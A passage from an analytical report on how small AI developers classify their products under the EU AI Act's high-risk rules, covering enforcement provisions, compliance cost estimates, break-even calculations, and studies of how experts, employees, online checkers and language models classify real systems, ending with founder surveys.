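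Misclassifying an AI system resembles the case with the jump, because the developer of a tool just over the line owes all the high-risk duties. The model therefore predicts that developers in mild doubt will be cautious. Since a tool is either high-risk or not, the founders cannot be more cautious by accepting slightly more of the label, but they can change the product. If they remove the marks for leadership experience and keep the mark for a driving licence, they reduce the chance that an authority will call the tool high-risk. They can keep removing marks until the lost sales outweigh the reduction in risk.

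The model is also relevant to the dispute over whether the Commission reads the filter too narrowly. Calfee and Craswell find that a stricter standard usually makes firms more careful, though by less than the standard changes. But if a firm has already gone past the most likely position of the line, tightening the standard can leave it where extra care hardly changes its chance of liability, and it may then take less care than before. A narrower filter could have this effect on a developer who had relied on a generous reading and now sees little hope of qualifying.

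Uncertainty also harms firms that choose well. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, the law professors Baker and Raskolnikov show that more legal uncertainty makes firms worse off if larger breaches attract more enforcement or higher sanctions. This is because a firm gains nothing by exceeding the requirement by a wide margin, but loses more if it misses by a wide margin. Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large, well-advised companies sometimes accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. A small developer might likewise accept a less favourable filter if it were clear.

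### Who pays to learn what the law means

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 90 km/h, while a court decides what a standard like "drive at a reasonable speed" requires afterwards, when it judges what a driver did. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be simple or very complex.

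Lawmakers do the work of defining a rule once, while everyone subject to a standard has to predict how a court will apply it. So a rule is usually more efficient when many people face the same question, and a standard when the question seldom arises. The AI Act contains both. "Ranks job applicants" is close to a rule, and "materially influences" is a standard. The Commission's draft guidelines spell out some of what the standard means in advance, but firms still have to predict how a court will apply it.

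Predicting how an uncertain rule will be applied costs about the same whether a firm has one product or many. If a legal opinion costs €15,000 (an invented figure), a vendor with thirty similar hiring tools pays €500 per tool, while a startup with one product pays the full amount for it. The vendor can also reuse what it learned the next year. The startup may never face the question again, in which case most of what it learned is wasted. If a thousand startups each buy an opinion on the same point, they spend €15 million in total and may get different answers.

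Many small firms will probably buy less advice than a large vendor would, and so remain more uncertain about what the rule requires. In the bias-testing example, this places them lower in the table, away from the rows where firms overshoot. Two companies with the same software and equally honest managers could therefore respond to the same vague phrase in opposite ways, because only one could afford the advice that would reduce its uncertainty.

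Precise rules have drawbacks too, because they can cover too much or too little. Suppose lawmakers declared every tool that puts a mark beside an applicant's name high-risk. Founders could learn that rule in a minute, but it would cover harmless marks such as "application received", and a developer could avoid it by changing the order of the names instead. Kaplow treats this problem as one consideration in choosing between rules and standards.

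### What an authority can do after a wrong guess

In the model, D is everything a firm loses if an authority rejects its classification. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the mid-2026 amendments, changes some of the Act's penalty rules in Article 99 but does not change Article 80, which covers wrongly claimed exemptions.

Article 80, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, provides for fines only when a firm deliberately misclassifies its system or fails to bring it into compliance by the authority's deadline. A founder who makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time therefore faces no fine under Article 80. An authority might still argue that the firm breached its duties as a provider in the meantime, which Article 99 penalises separately.

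As worded, Article 80 covers only systems for which the provider claimed the filter. If a provider placed its system outside Annex III altogether, an authority would probably have to use Article 79, which covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. A five-person firm could hardly produce the full documentation for a high-risk system in that time, so in practice it would have to withdraw the system. Claiming the filter makes a provider easier to find, but it may lead to gentler treatment.

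Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large firms, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. For a startup with a turnover of €2 million, the cap is €60,000. Giving misleading information to an authority could add up to €20,000, or 1% of turnover. The percentage applies to turnover in the previous financial year, so on a literal reading a startup with no sales that year would face a cap of zero.

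These are maximums, and an actual fine on the startup could be well below €60,000. Authorities must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, whether the firm cooperated, and any money the firm saved by breaking the rules.

### What compliance would cost

The most quoted estimate is that a firm with 50 staff would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one high-risk product to market, assuming it starts without the written procedures of a quality management system. This estimate comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which outside researchers prepared for the Commission's 2021 proposal.

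The cost figures are based on two interviews with one expert on health software at Philips, who described a company of 100 people launching a medical device. The researchers treated about half of most costs as fixed and scaled the rest by the number of staff. At a workshop, six of eleven respondents called the expert's estimates the most realistic. Most participants also thought the study's wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

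The European Commission study's formula gives a cost of about €172,000 to €244,000 for a firm of five. That is about four fifths of the cost for a firm ten times the size, because the fixed costs alone come to at least €167,100. But these totals include outside audits, which the maker of a hiring tool does not need. Without audits, the cost falls to roughly €127,000 to €180,000. About half of the lower figure would pay a sixth employee to oversee the system full time. The Act also lets the smallest firms use a simplified quality system, which could reduce the cost further.

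The Commission's estimate is far lower. In late 2025, when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, it repeated its earlier estimate that a company already following standard business procedures would pay at most about €10,000, plus another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification of some systems. It added that costs might be about 34% higher without harmonised standards, but that figure comes from a survey with only 44 responses, almost half of them from firms with more than 750 employees.

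Most of the gap comes from the quality management system. *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), from the US technology think tank ITIF, says Commission staff left this cost out because they believed most companies making AI already had such a system. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* included it and warned that a small or mid-sized firm could pay up to €400,000. CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission's study, objected. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggested that Mueller had added the highest set-up cost of about €330,000 to a year's maintenance of €71,400, and pointed out that only a firm with no quality system would pay the full amount. Tech Monitor quoted a similar reply, which called such a firm a "truly exceptional case".

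Such a firm would be exceptional among makers of lifts or medical devices, which have worked under product safety law for decades, but it seems ordinary among five-person companies that sell hiring software. CEPS is right that €400,000 is an upper limit, but the Commission assumes in its €10,000 estimate that the startup has already done the most expensive part of the work. The most accurate estimate available for the startup is probably €127,000 to €180,000, although it is based on one expert's experience with medical devices.

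### The startup's calculation

The most often quoted estimate is that a 50-person startup would spend €216,000 on compliance in the first year. Suppose, using invented figures, that the startup has a turnover of €2 million and would lose €500,000 if an authority had its product pulled from the market. If the founders claim the exemption, turn out to be wrong and are caught, the startup loses that amount plus the largest possible fine, €560,000 in total. Complying is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of being both in breach and caught is above 216,000 ÷ 560,000, or about 39%.

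The 39% is the chance that a tool is high-risk multiplied by the chance that an authority catches it if it is. Founders who think their tool is 70% likely to be high-risk would need to expect an authority to catch at least 55% of such tools for compliance to be cheaper. For founders who put the chance of being in breach below 39%, compliance would cost more than not complying even if the authority caught everyone. The result changes a lot when the inputs change.

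| Change to the starting figures | Cost of complying | Loss if caught | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €216,000 | €560,000 | 39% |
| High end of the 50-person estimate | €319,000 | €560,000 | 57% |
| Five staff, with outside audits | €172,000 | €560,000 | 31% |
| Five staff, no outside audits | €127,000 | €560,000 | 23% |
| Commission's figure of €10,000 | €10,000 | €560,000 | 2% |
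| Three years of compliance, not one | €359,000 | €560,000 | 64% |
| Honest mistake, so no fine | €216,000 | €500,000 | 43% |
| Smaller loss of business (€250,000) | €216,000 | €310,000 | 70% |

The cost of compliance is the most important unknown. The break-even chance is 2% with the Commission's figure and 57% with the high end of its researchers' estimate. Almost any founder with a real doubt should comply if it is 2%, but if it is 57%, even a founder who expects to lose the legal argument might not comply and hope to go unnoticed.

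Removing the fine would raise the break-even chance only from 39% to 43%, because the startup's main loss is the product itself. If small firms faced the higher of the two caps, as large firms do, a maximum fine of €15 million would lower the break-even chance to just over 1%, but it would also be many times what it takes to bankrupt the startup. Lawmakers had good reason to spare small firms that risk, but under the lower cap most of the deterrence comes from the threat of losing the product.

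The same figures can be used to estimate what legal advice might be worth. Suppose the founders see a 50% chance that the tool is high-risk and a 60% chance that an authority would catch it if so. The chance that it is both high-risk and caught is 30%, so they claim the exemption, at an expected cost of €168,000. If they knew for certain whether the tool was high-risk, they would comply only if it was, and their expected cost would fall to €108,000. Certainty would therefore be worth €60,000 to them. No adviser can provide it before the Court of Justice has ruled, and a lawyer's memo that raised the founders' estimate from 50% to 55% would not change their decision.

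### Redesign and exit as cheaper options

Founders have more than two choices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that removing the requirement marks takes €30,000 of work and loses €70,000 in sales. The founders still have a 5% chance of being in breach and caught, which adds an expected €28,000 and brings the total cost of the redesign to €128,000. If they drop recruiters and sell to job seekers instead, they lose €180,000 in profit but face none of this risk.

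With these options available, compliance at €216,000 is never the cheapest choice. The founders should claim the exemption if they think the chance of being in breach and caught is below about 23%, and redesign if it is higher. If they couldn't redesign, they should leave the recruitment market once the chance passed 32%, which would still cost less than complying. The 39% threshold matters only to a developer that can't cheaply change its product or its customers.

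The result depends heavily on why customers buy the tool. If recruiters buy it mainly for its marks and removing them loses €200,000 in sales, redesign costs more than compliance. If compliance costs only €127,000, it costs about as much as redesign, and the founders might reasonably keep the better product. Cheaper compliance could therefore keep useful features on the market, even if the legal test became no clearer.

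Some early evidence supports the prediction about exit. The European Commission study reports that some interviewees might avoid making regulated AI systems altogether, and adds that small firms may lack the funds to enter that market. The interviewees stated these intentions before the law existed, and the study did not count how many firms would act on them.

### Customers, investors and founders

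Customers can punish a firm before any official acts. A recruitment agency might refuse to buy a tool that has no high-risk file, or leave after reading that an authority has opened an inquiry. If customers of the startup's other products also left, raising the loss of business from €500,000 to €1 million, the break-even chance in the first calculation would fall to about 20%. Customers may also reward compliance. If the startup won a contract worth €100,000 in profit because it had a complete file, the net cost of complying would be €116,000 and the break-even chance about 21%.

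So far there is less sign of pressure from investors. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of 628 German AI startups, found no difference in private funding between risk tiers. The study presents this as a purely descriptive finding, and it does not show how investors would react to one company's doubtful classification. Many investors may not have considered the question, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

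The calculations also require a probability of being caught, which founders do not know. No authority has yet enforced these rules, so nobody can say whether it is 5% or 50%. A founder who wants to avoid the worst outcome might comply at any plausible figure, while an optimistic one might assume that officials have more important targets. Founders often hold most of their wealth in the company, which gives them a reason to avoid risk. But they have also chosen to start a company, which suggests that they tolerate risk better than most people.

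People may also weigh the chance of breaking the law differently from the chance of being caught. The model treats an 80% chance of breaking the law with a 50% chance of being caught the same as a 50% chance of breaking it with an 80% chance of being caught, because both give a 40% chance of being fined. But an honest founder may well refuse to sell the product in the first case and feel comfortable selling it in the second, where it could easily be legal. Some founders will also comply, whatever the expected fine, because they do not want their software to treat applicants unfairly.

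The smallest firms, however, may be the least responsive to penalties, because owners who are not personally liable can lose no more than the firm is worth. If everything the startup owns, including its future business, is worth €150,000, even certain detection would cost its owners less than the €216,000 needed to comply. They probably could not raise that money anyway. A higher fine would not change their decision, but making compliance or redesign cheaper might.

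### Visible procedures as an answer to vague law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered a different account in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), based on how US employers responded to civil rights law. The law was vague about what counted as discrimination, emphasised procedure more than results, and was weakly enforced. Employers therefore created visible structures, such as anti-discrimination offices and written policies. Some of these changed how employers treated workers, while others mainly signalled that employers took the law seriously. In later work, Edelman and her colleagues argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, and that employers therefore helped to decide what the law meant.

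In the earlier model, a visible procedure is a cheap way to lower P. For a few thousand euros, and without changing any code, the founders might adopt an AI ethics policy, fill in a law firm's classification template and appoint one of themselves "head of responsible AI". The AI Act gives them some reason to do so, because authorities must consider a firm's organisational measures when they set a fine.

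Edelman's theory also suggests that developers will copy one another. If most makers of hiring software use similar templates to claim a "narrow procedural task", officials who see many such files may start to regard the claim as normal. The large vendors and law firms that write the templates would then have more influence over what the filter means than the startups that fill them in. Small developers could benefit from a cheap, widely accepted answer, but job applicants would gain nothing if the template left the products unchanged.

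It is too early to say whether this will happen under the AI Act. The Commission published its draft guidelines before a common reading of the filter could develop, and authorities can inspect the software as well as the documentation. Edelman also studied employers who had to show fair treatment across a whole workplace, while a product regulator can test a single tool. A template is most likely to pass for compliance where officials lack the time or skill to test the tool itself.

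## How consistently practitioners, experts and software classify real systems

The founders' calculation starts from a guess about how likely their tool is to be high-risk. Several research groups have applied the Act's test to real products, and their results show how often informed people disagree and why.

### Expert classifications

In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes AI in industry, used drafts of the Act to classify 106 systems that companies were already using for functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. It classified 19 systems as high-risk (18%) and 44 as low-risk (42%), thought that one might be illegal, and could not decide about the other 42 (40%). The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how many of the undecided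 systems turned out to be high-risk.

How often a system's classification was unclear depended heavily on what the system was for. The Initiative classified nine of the ten human resources systems as high-risk and thirteen of the fourteen marketing systems as low-risk, but it could not classify seven of the ten in accounting and finance. Several of the undecided cases depended on when a company acts "on behalf of" law enforcement. For example, banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering, and the draft did not make clear whether this made their software a law enforcement tool.

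Some of the doubt came from reading the draft very literally. The draft covered systems that allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, so the Initiative listed a food brand's recipe chatbot as undecided because the chatbot makes personal suggestions and then tells people what to do, such as how to peel a pineapple. Later in the same report, the Initiative concluded that a cooking chatbot is probably not high-risk. After talking to EU institutions, it also thought that most of its undecided cases could be low-risk. It still assumed, without testing this, that companies in doubt would over-comply by choosing the high-risk tier.

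In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023), two computer scientists and a legal scholar separately read short descriptions of AI projects in a public German database and chose a risk tier for each under the Commission's 2021 draft. They then met to compare answers and settled on a tier for 514 projects. For 311 of these (60.5%), all three had chosen the same tier before any discussion. If they had chosen at random, using each tier in the same proportions, all three would have agreed on about 26%.

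The 60.5% figure excludes the projects that were hardest to classify. The reviewers dropped 70 during their meetings because the descriptions were too thin, and another 21 because they could not agree even after long discussion. If these 91 projects count as failures to agree, the three reviewers gave the same answer straight away for only 51% of projects.

Most of the other disagreements ended quickly once the legal scholar explained a term or the computer scientists explained the technology. At least one reviewer was unsure about 139 projects, but all three were unsure about only three of them. The level of agreement stayed about the same as the reviewers worked through the list, so practice made little difference. A startup usually has the technical knowledge but not the legal knowledge, so a founder and a lawyer might resolve more doubts together than either could alone.

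Agreement does not prove that the reviewers were right. They had also made it easier to agree by adopting a rule to choose the strictest tier when several could apply. An authority might not follow that rule.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a related non-profit, ran the largest of these exercises, the study of 628 German startups mentioned earlier, using the final text of the Act. Five language models proposed a risk tier for each product from online descriptions, and human reviewers checked the results. They could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk product, 147 (26.3%) had a product that required disclosure but none that was high-risk, and 270 (48.3%) had only low-risk products.

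### The 5% to 15% estimate

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, disputed this in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), which described the definition of high risk as expansive and asked for a substitute assessment. The three studies all found higher shares than the Commission expected.

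| Source | What it counted | Law it applied | High-risk | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | All AI applications (an estimate) | Its 2021 proposal | 5–15% | None |
| appliedAI Initiative | 106 systems in use at companies | Drafts from 2021 and 2022 | 18% | 42 of the 106 |
| Hauer and colleagues | 514 German AI projects | The 2021 draft | 31% | 21 more projects |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | 559 German AI startups | The final Act, without the filter | 25% | 69 more startups |

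The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high risk, while the Institute counted companies and gave each one the tier of its riskiest product. The Institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German startups, which may be true, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 628 startups had 2,451 uses of AI, or about four each. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, those uses would make up just under 6% of the total, near the bottom of the Commission's range.

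The choice of sample matters as much. The appliedAI Initiative took about ten systems from each of ten business functions, so human resources made up nearly a tenth of its sample, regardless of its share of the AI that companies use. Without the human resources systems, the high-risk share falls from 18% to about 10%. In Hauer and colleagues' sample, 98 of the 160 high-risk projects were medical devices, which already needed safety approval. Only 25 of the 514 projects, or 5%, were high-risk because of a use on the Annex III list. The database contained only projects that someone had chosen to submit.

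All three studies probably overstate the high-risk share under the current law, because none of them fully applied the filter. The 2021 draft had no filter, and the Institute left the filter out because there was no official guidance on it yet. Nobody knows how many of the 142 startups could use it. The 2026 amendments, as adopted, also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which could move some products out of the high-risk tier. The Institute had expected the amendments to have no material effect on its results because it believed they changed only the dates.

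Other changes to the law had the opposite effect. For example, later drafts added life and health insurance pricing to Annex III, a use that Hauer and colleagues did not count.

The studies suggest that a company whose main business is selling AI is more likely to be subject to the high-risk rules than the Commission's 5% to 15% figure implies, though they do not show that the figure is wrong for AI applications as a whole. For a small developer, the share of companies with a high-risk product may be more useful than the share of applications that are high risk, because a startup with one high-risk product and three ordinary ones still has to set up procedures for the high-risk one.

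### Missing facts and unclear law

Reviewers who work from websites can be unsure because they lack a fact about the product, or because they have the facts but don't know how the law applies. This report calls only the second problem ambiguity. The Institute reported the 69 startups it left undecided as a single group, but its examples show that the two problems need different remedies.

One product tracks people's movements from ordinary video, for customers such as sports organisations and medical clinics. The reviewers could not tell whether it can also identify the people in the video, which matters because Annex III covers some biometric systems. The developer knows whether it can, and so has no legal doubt on that point, even though the study lists the product as undecided.

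A second startup sells software that analyses lithium-ion batteries to improve their safety, performance and lifespan. The software's risk tier depends on whether it performs a safety function and where customers use it, for example in critical infrastructure or in a regulated product. The developer can settle part of this by stating which batteries the software is for and what customers should do with its predictions. But the developer may still not know whether a warning counts as a safety component when the battery has its own cut-off.

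Hauer and colleagues had the same difficulty with three products that predict when machines need maintenance. If conventional checks would catch a fault that the software missed, the software is presumably not a safety component. But the reviewers pointed out that companies may drop those checks as they come to trust the software. The product could then become high-risk without its code changing, and its developer might never find out.

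Software that plans work shifts involves both problems. The Institute thought it could be low-risk if it relies on neutral information, such as how many customers a shop expects, and could easily be high-risk if it relies on characteristics of the employees. Developers know which data their software uses, so they can classify a product at either extreme. Software that assigns the forklift only to people with a forklift licence is harder to classify, because a licence is a characteristic of the employee, but using it to decide who may drive is hardly a judgement of the person.

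Outside reviewers may therefore overestimate a developer's doubt. They may also underestimate it, because a website usually describes one clear use, while the developer knows about customers who use the product for something else. Better guidance would help with the forklift licence and the battery cut-off, but the developer of the video product only has to describe its software properly.

A founder can look up similar products in the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database September 2024* (2024), which combines the Initiative's 106 systems with 535 from Hauer and colleagues. But reviewers classified all of these before April 2023, so the entries reflect drafts of the law and are only a rough guide.

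### Employees who classified their own systems

People who build or manage a system know more about it than outside reviewers do. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) asked 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff to classify AI systems with a web tool. The tool's questions covered the definition of AI, the banned practices, product safety laws, Annex III, the filter and profiling. Eleven employees used it while researchers watched, and 67 used it alone.

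Half of the observed employees who answered a follow-up questionnaire agreed that they felt confident using the tool by themselves. Of the 67 employees who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine of those named the question about whether another EU law covers the product and requires an outside safety check. To answer it, an employee has to know about 20 product laws, which of them require such a check, and when. The hiring startup can skip most of this, but a startup that makes robots or medical software cannot.

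In the observed sessions, several employees answered the question about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, although the classification depends on its intended purpose. Others knew the term "safety component" from machinery law, which defines it differently, and could easily have applied the wrong definition without noticing. People whose products were unfinished or had many functions, as is often the case at early-stage startups, also found the questions harder.

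The study measured how difficult employees found classification and how confident they were, which doesn't show whether they were right. The researchers saw some employees misclassify their systems, but they did not check everyone's answers against a correct one, so nobody can calculate an error rate. They also concluded that the tool's explanations and examples improved confidence and consistency, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group without those features.

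No participant worked at a small firm. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that the results still apply to small firms because the employees worked without help from the company's specialists. This argument is reasonable when it comes to what the employees knew, and many of them were technical developers or product managers, much like the staff of a startup. It is less convincing about their motives, because an employee of a huge company does not risk losing the whole business if one system turns out to be high-risk.

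The employees opened definitions and examples more often than any other kind of help, and the researchers judged references to the legal text the least effective kind. Only six of the 67 clicked for an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire they rated access to an expert as the most helpful feature. Apparently, most people need a good example, and a few badly need a person to talk to.

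In an earlier experiment, Hanif and colleagues turned a draft of the Act into a decision tree and tested whether people without legal training could use it to classify AI systems correctly. Schnitzer and colleagues say the experiment gave early evidence that self-service classification is feasible. However, the draft differed from the final law, so the result does not show how well people would apply today's filter.

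### Online checkers

A founder who cannot afford a lawyer may well turn to a free online checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Most were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as model documentation.

The researchers tested the eight questionnaires on six invented cases, each a fairly standard example of one category, such as a CV-screening tool for high risk and a spam filter for minimal risk. They did not determine the correct legal answer for every result, so they give no overall accuracy rate, but they found several clear errors. One checker labelled a system illegal as soon as the user ticked "real-time biometric identification", although the ban covers only certain law enforcement uses in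 public places. To continue, the user had to deny that the system did real-time identification.

The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained hedges such as "may" or "likely", and for the European Commission's own checker the figure was 83%. Some hedging is right, since a questionnaire cannot cover everything about a product. But Tao and colleagues complain that the reports seldom separate doubt about the user's facts from doubt about the law. They recommend that a report give a provisional answer, name the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer. The hiring startup could act on such a report, but not on one that only classifies its tool as possibly high-risk.

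The chatbots had a different weakness, which was that their classification of the same system could change. One chatbot classified a system as illegal when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5, a newer language model. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from illegal to high-risk after the user objected. The objection corrected a mistake in this case, but a founder who objected to a correct answer might get it changed just as easily.

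None of the 12 checkers tested whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. If the founders describe their requirement marks as "formatting", a questionnaire will accept that description. The founders themselves then decide whether a mark evaluates an applicant, which is the hardest part of the classification, before the software does anything.

### Language models

The appliedAI Institute for Europe had five language models vote on a label for each product. It reported how often the label with the most votes matched its human reviewers' final decision. The table shows this comparison for the 559 startups.

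| Reviewers' decision | Models: high-risk | Models: disclosure duties | Models: low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models and the reviewers agreed on 501 startups, or 89.6%. Nearly all the errors overstated the risk. The models labelled 49 of the 270 low-risk startups high-risk, and they never gave a lower-risk label to a startup that the reviewers considered high-risk. Judged against the reviewers' classifications, low-risk labels were therefore almost always right, while 28% of the high-risk labels were wrong. If every startup had relied on the models' labels, 57 might have prepared for duties they did not have.

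These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. The reviewers saw each label before deciding and changed it only if they disagreed, so they may have accepted mistakes they would not have made themselves. That makes the absence of any missed high-risk startup a little suspicious. The Institute also left out the 69 startups that nobody could classify, and it rewrote the models' instructions when early checks showed repeated errors. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

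In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of reviewers following the machine by setting the right answers in advance. They had a language model write 339 imaginary cases, each designed to fit one risk tier, and then had another AI system look up relevant passages and identify the tier. That system's F1 score was 0.85 for high-risk cases and 0.87 for illegal ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases in a tier that a system finds with the share of its labels for that tier that are right.

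This is a good score, but the test may have been easy. The model that wrote the cases had instructions to make each one fit its tier, so the set probably contains few products like the hiring startup's, which sits close to a boundary. The answers themselves are also questionable, because the researchers defined the limited-risk tier partly by the Act's data governance rules, which apply to high-risk systems.

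In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested five assistants built for this kind of work and three general-purpose systems on 110 questions about the Act that experts had written or edited. Some questions asked only for a definition. Others described a situation, such as a contractor adapting a vendor's AI system to run a region's gas supply, and asked which rules decide the system's classification. In a harder version of the test, a simulated user warned the assistant that its answer might contain errors, and the researchers marked its next answer.

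Only two of the five specialised assistants consistently did better than the general-purpose systems, so a startup that pays for a compliance assistant may get no better answers than from an ordinary chatbot with web search. The overall score also included speed, brevity and correct references, so it does not measure how often any assistant would classify a product correctly. The questions covered the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the amendments.

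Software is most useful to the hiring startup in clear cases. A current model can probably recognise that a tool for ranking applicants is high-risk. No test so far shows that software can reliably classify a tool that falls between two of the Commission's examples, where experts might also disagree. The founders could ask several models and treat disagreement as a reason to see a lawyer. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the models may all make the same mistake.

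### Reading the rules in one's own favour

Unlike the expert reviewers, a founder stands to gain from a lighter tier. Tao and colleagues warn that users may learn to get a lighter classification from a checker by leaving out facts, choosing vague descriptions or repeating the question, but they did not test whether users do this. Laboratory experiments suggest that people may also judge in their own favour without intending to deceive.

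In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Ambiguity in Other-Regarding Behavior* (2010), Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber let participants choose between a fairer division of money and one that gave them more but left another person's payment to a lottery. Participants chose the selfish division more often when the lottery's odds were vague than when they knew the odds, apparently because vague odds let them believe the other person would do well. The difference disappeared when participants had first evaluated lotteries with vague odds without having a selfish choice to justify.

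In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009), the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman found that people are more willing to risk a penalty when it is unclear what the law means than when it is unclear whether anyone will enforce it, even if the overall chance of a penalty is the same. A vague rule lets people do what they already wanted to do and still think of themselves as law-abiding.

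It is uncertain how far these results apply to companies. The participants decided quickly and alone, with little at stake and no lawyer. The written assessment that the filter requires should discourage the weakest arguments, and larger firms also have staff whose job is to object. But a founder has much more to gain than the participants did, and in a five-person company everyone's salary may depend on the same answer. A founder can also keep asking lawyers or chatbots until one of them agrees.

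Self-interest can also favour the stricter tier. A founder who fears losing the product may see danger in every unclear phrase, and a lawyer advising the startup has more to lose if the client is penalised than if the client does unnecessary paperwork.

The lottery experiment suggests a simple precaution. Before classifying their own tool, the founders could write down what they would count as "evaluating" an applicant and apply that definition to a competitor's product. If they would call the competitor's requirement marks high-risk, they should have a good reason to treat their own differently. Researchers could measure the bias by asking developers to classify both their own product and a similar one, and asking outside experts to classify the same two products.

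## What small firms say they do and plan to do

Several organisations have surveyed or interviewed founders about their response to the AI Act, because outsiders cannot observe some of it, such as which products founders decided not to build. The high-risk rules did not yet apply when the founders answered, so most answers describe preparations and intentions. Many of the organisations that paid for the research wanted the law changed.

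### Founders and investors in 2022

*AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) covered 113 AI startups and other developers in six EU countries while the Act was still a draft. The appliedAI Initiative, where Liebl and Klein worked, ran the survey with national AI associations and used the results to argue for a narrower high-risk category. The law has changed so much since then that the survey is now mainly of historical interest.

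Founders had to say which risk tier their main product would fall into. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, about 33% chose high-risk and 15% were unsure. Liebl and Klein reported that 33% to 50% of the systems would be high-risk, so the upper figure seems to count every unsure founder as high-risk. It would be more accurate to report the two groups separately, as founders' own assessments. More than a third of the startups had not looked at the Act before the survey. appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), a slide version of the results, quotes one respondent who found the definitions of high-risk systems "still too vague".

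Liebl and Klein also asked how companies would respond to the duties. About half (51%) expected the duties to slow their development work, and about 16% expected a positive effect. The share considering giving up AI or leaving the EU is 16% in the summary but about 12% in the main text. Respondents could choose more than one answer and gave 142 in total, so both figures may describe the same 18 or so answers, as a share of companies in the summary and a share of answers in the main text.

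The survey's answer choices left out some of the most likely responses. A founder could choose to stop developing AI or move it abroad, but could not choose to remove a feature, change the product's description or sell to different customers. The survey therefore cannot show how many founders would have redesigned their products, which was the cheapest option in some of the earlier calculations. The "neutral" answer was also oddly worded, because it stated that the costs of compliance outweighed the benefits.

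Before answering the question about cost, founders read that compliance would cost a 50-person company without a quality management system €193,000 to €330,050. About half of the 63 who answered gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000. Liebl and Klein treat this as support for the official estimate, but many founders may have repeated what they had just read. One startup with four staff replied that it could not estimate the cost.

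The survey also covered 15 venture capital firms. *EU AI Act*, Whittaker's summary of the results for a law firm, reports that nine would focus on low-risk startups and two on high-risk ones. Almost three quarters expected European AI startups to become less competitive. But 40% of the investors said they needed to learn more about the risk categories, and the questionnaire stated in advance that 38% of startups expected to be high-risk and another 17% might be.

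One investor said it had already moved a high-risk startup to the United States because of the regulatory risk. Others only gave advice, such as to avoid the rules if possible or to look for new opportunities in them. The appliedAI Institute for Europe later found that private funding did not differ between risk tiers, which suggests that investors had not acted on their stated preferences on a large scale, at least in Germany.

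A healthcare startup interviewed for the survey was developing software to warn intensive care staff of rising pressure in a patient's brain. Certification under medical device law would cost €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of about a year, and the founder could not estimate what the AI Act would add. Clearer rules would have reduced that uncertainty but not the cost of certification. The company was seriously considering giving up high-risk work and concentrating on its software for music and other creative work.

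### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have larger samples, but most ask about regulation in general. ACT, a trade association, hired the polling company TechnoMetrica to question small technology firms for *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, presents a survey by DutchBasecamp, which supports startups, in *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026).

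Two surveys that do mention the Act cover a wider range of businesses. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European businesses, AWS report finds* describes research that Amazon's cloud business commissioned. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* reports on a survey of entrepreneurs by the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK).

| Published by | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
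| ACT | 557 small technology firms in the EU and UK, 2025 | 58% of developers had delayed a launch because of regulation, and over a third had downgraded features |
| CCIA Europe | 155 founders and senior managers, February to June 2026 | In the past year, 45% had paused or cancelled features and 58% had delayed entering another EU country |
| Digital Watch | European businesses, not only small ones | 68% found the AI Act difficult to interpret |
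| KVK | 651 Dutch entrepreneurs, June 2025 | 2% to 3% were preparing for the AI Act, and over half had no plans to |

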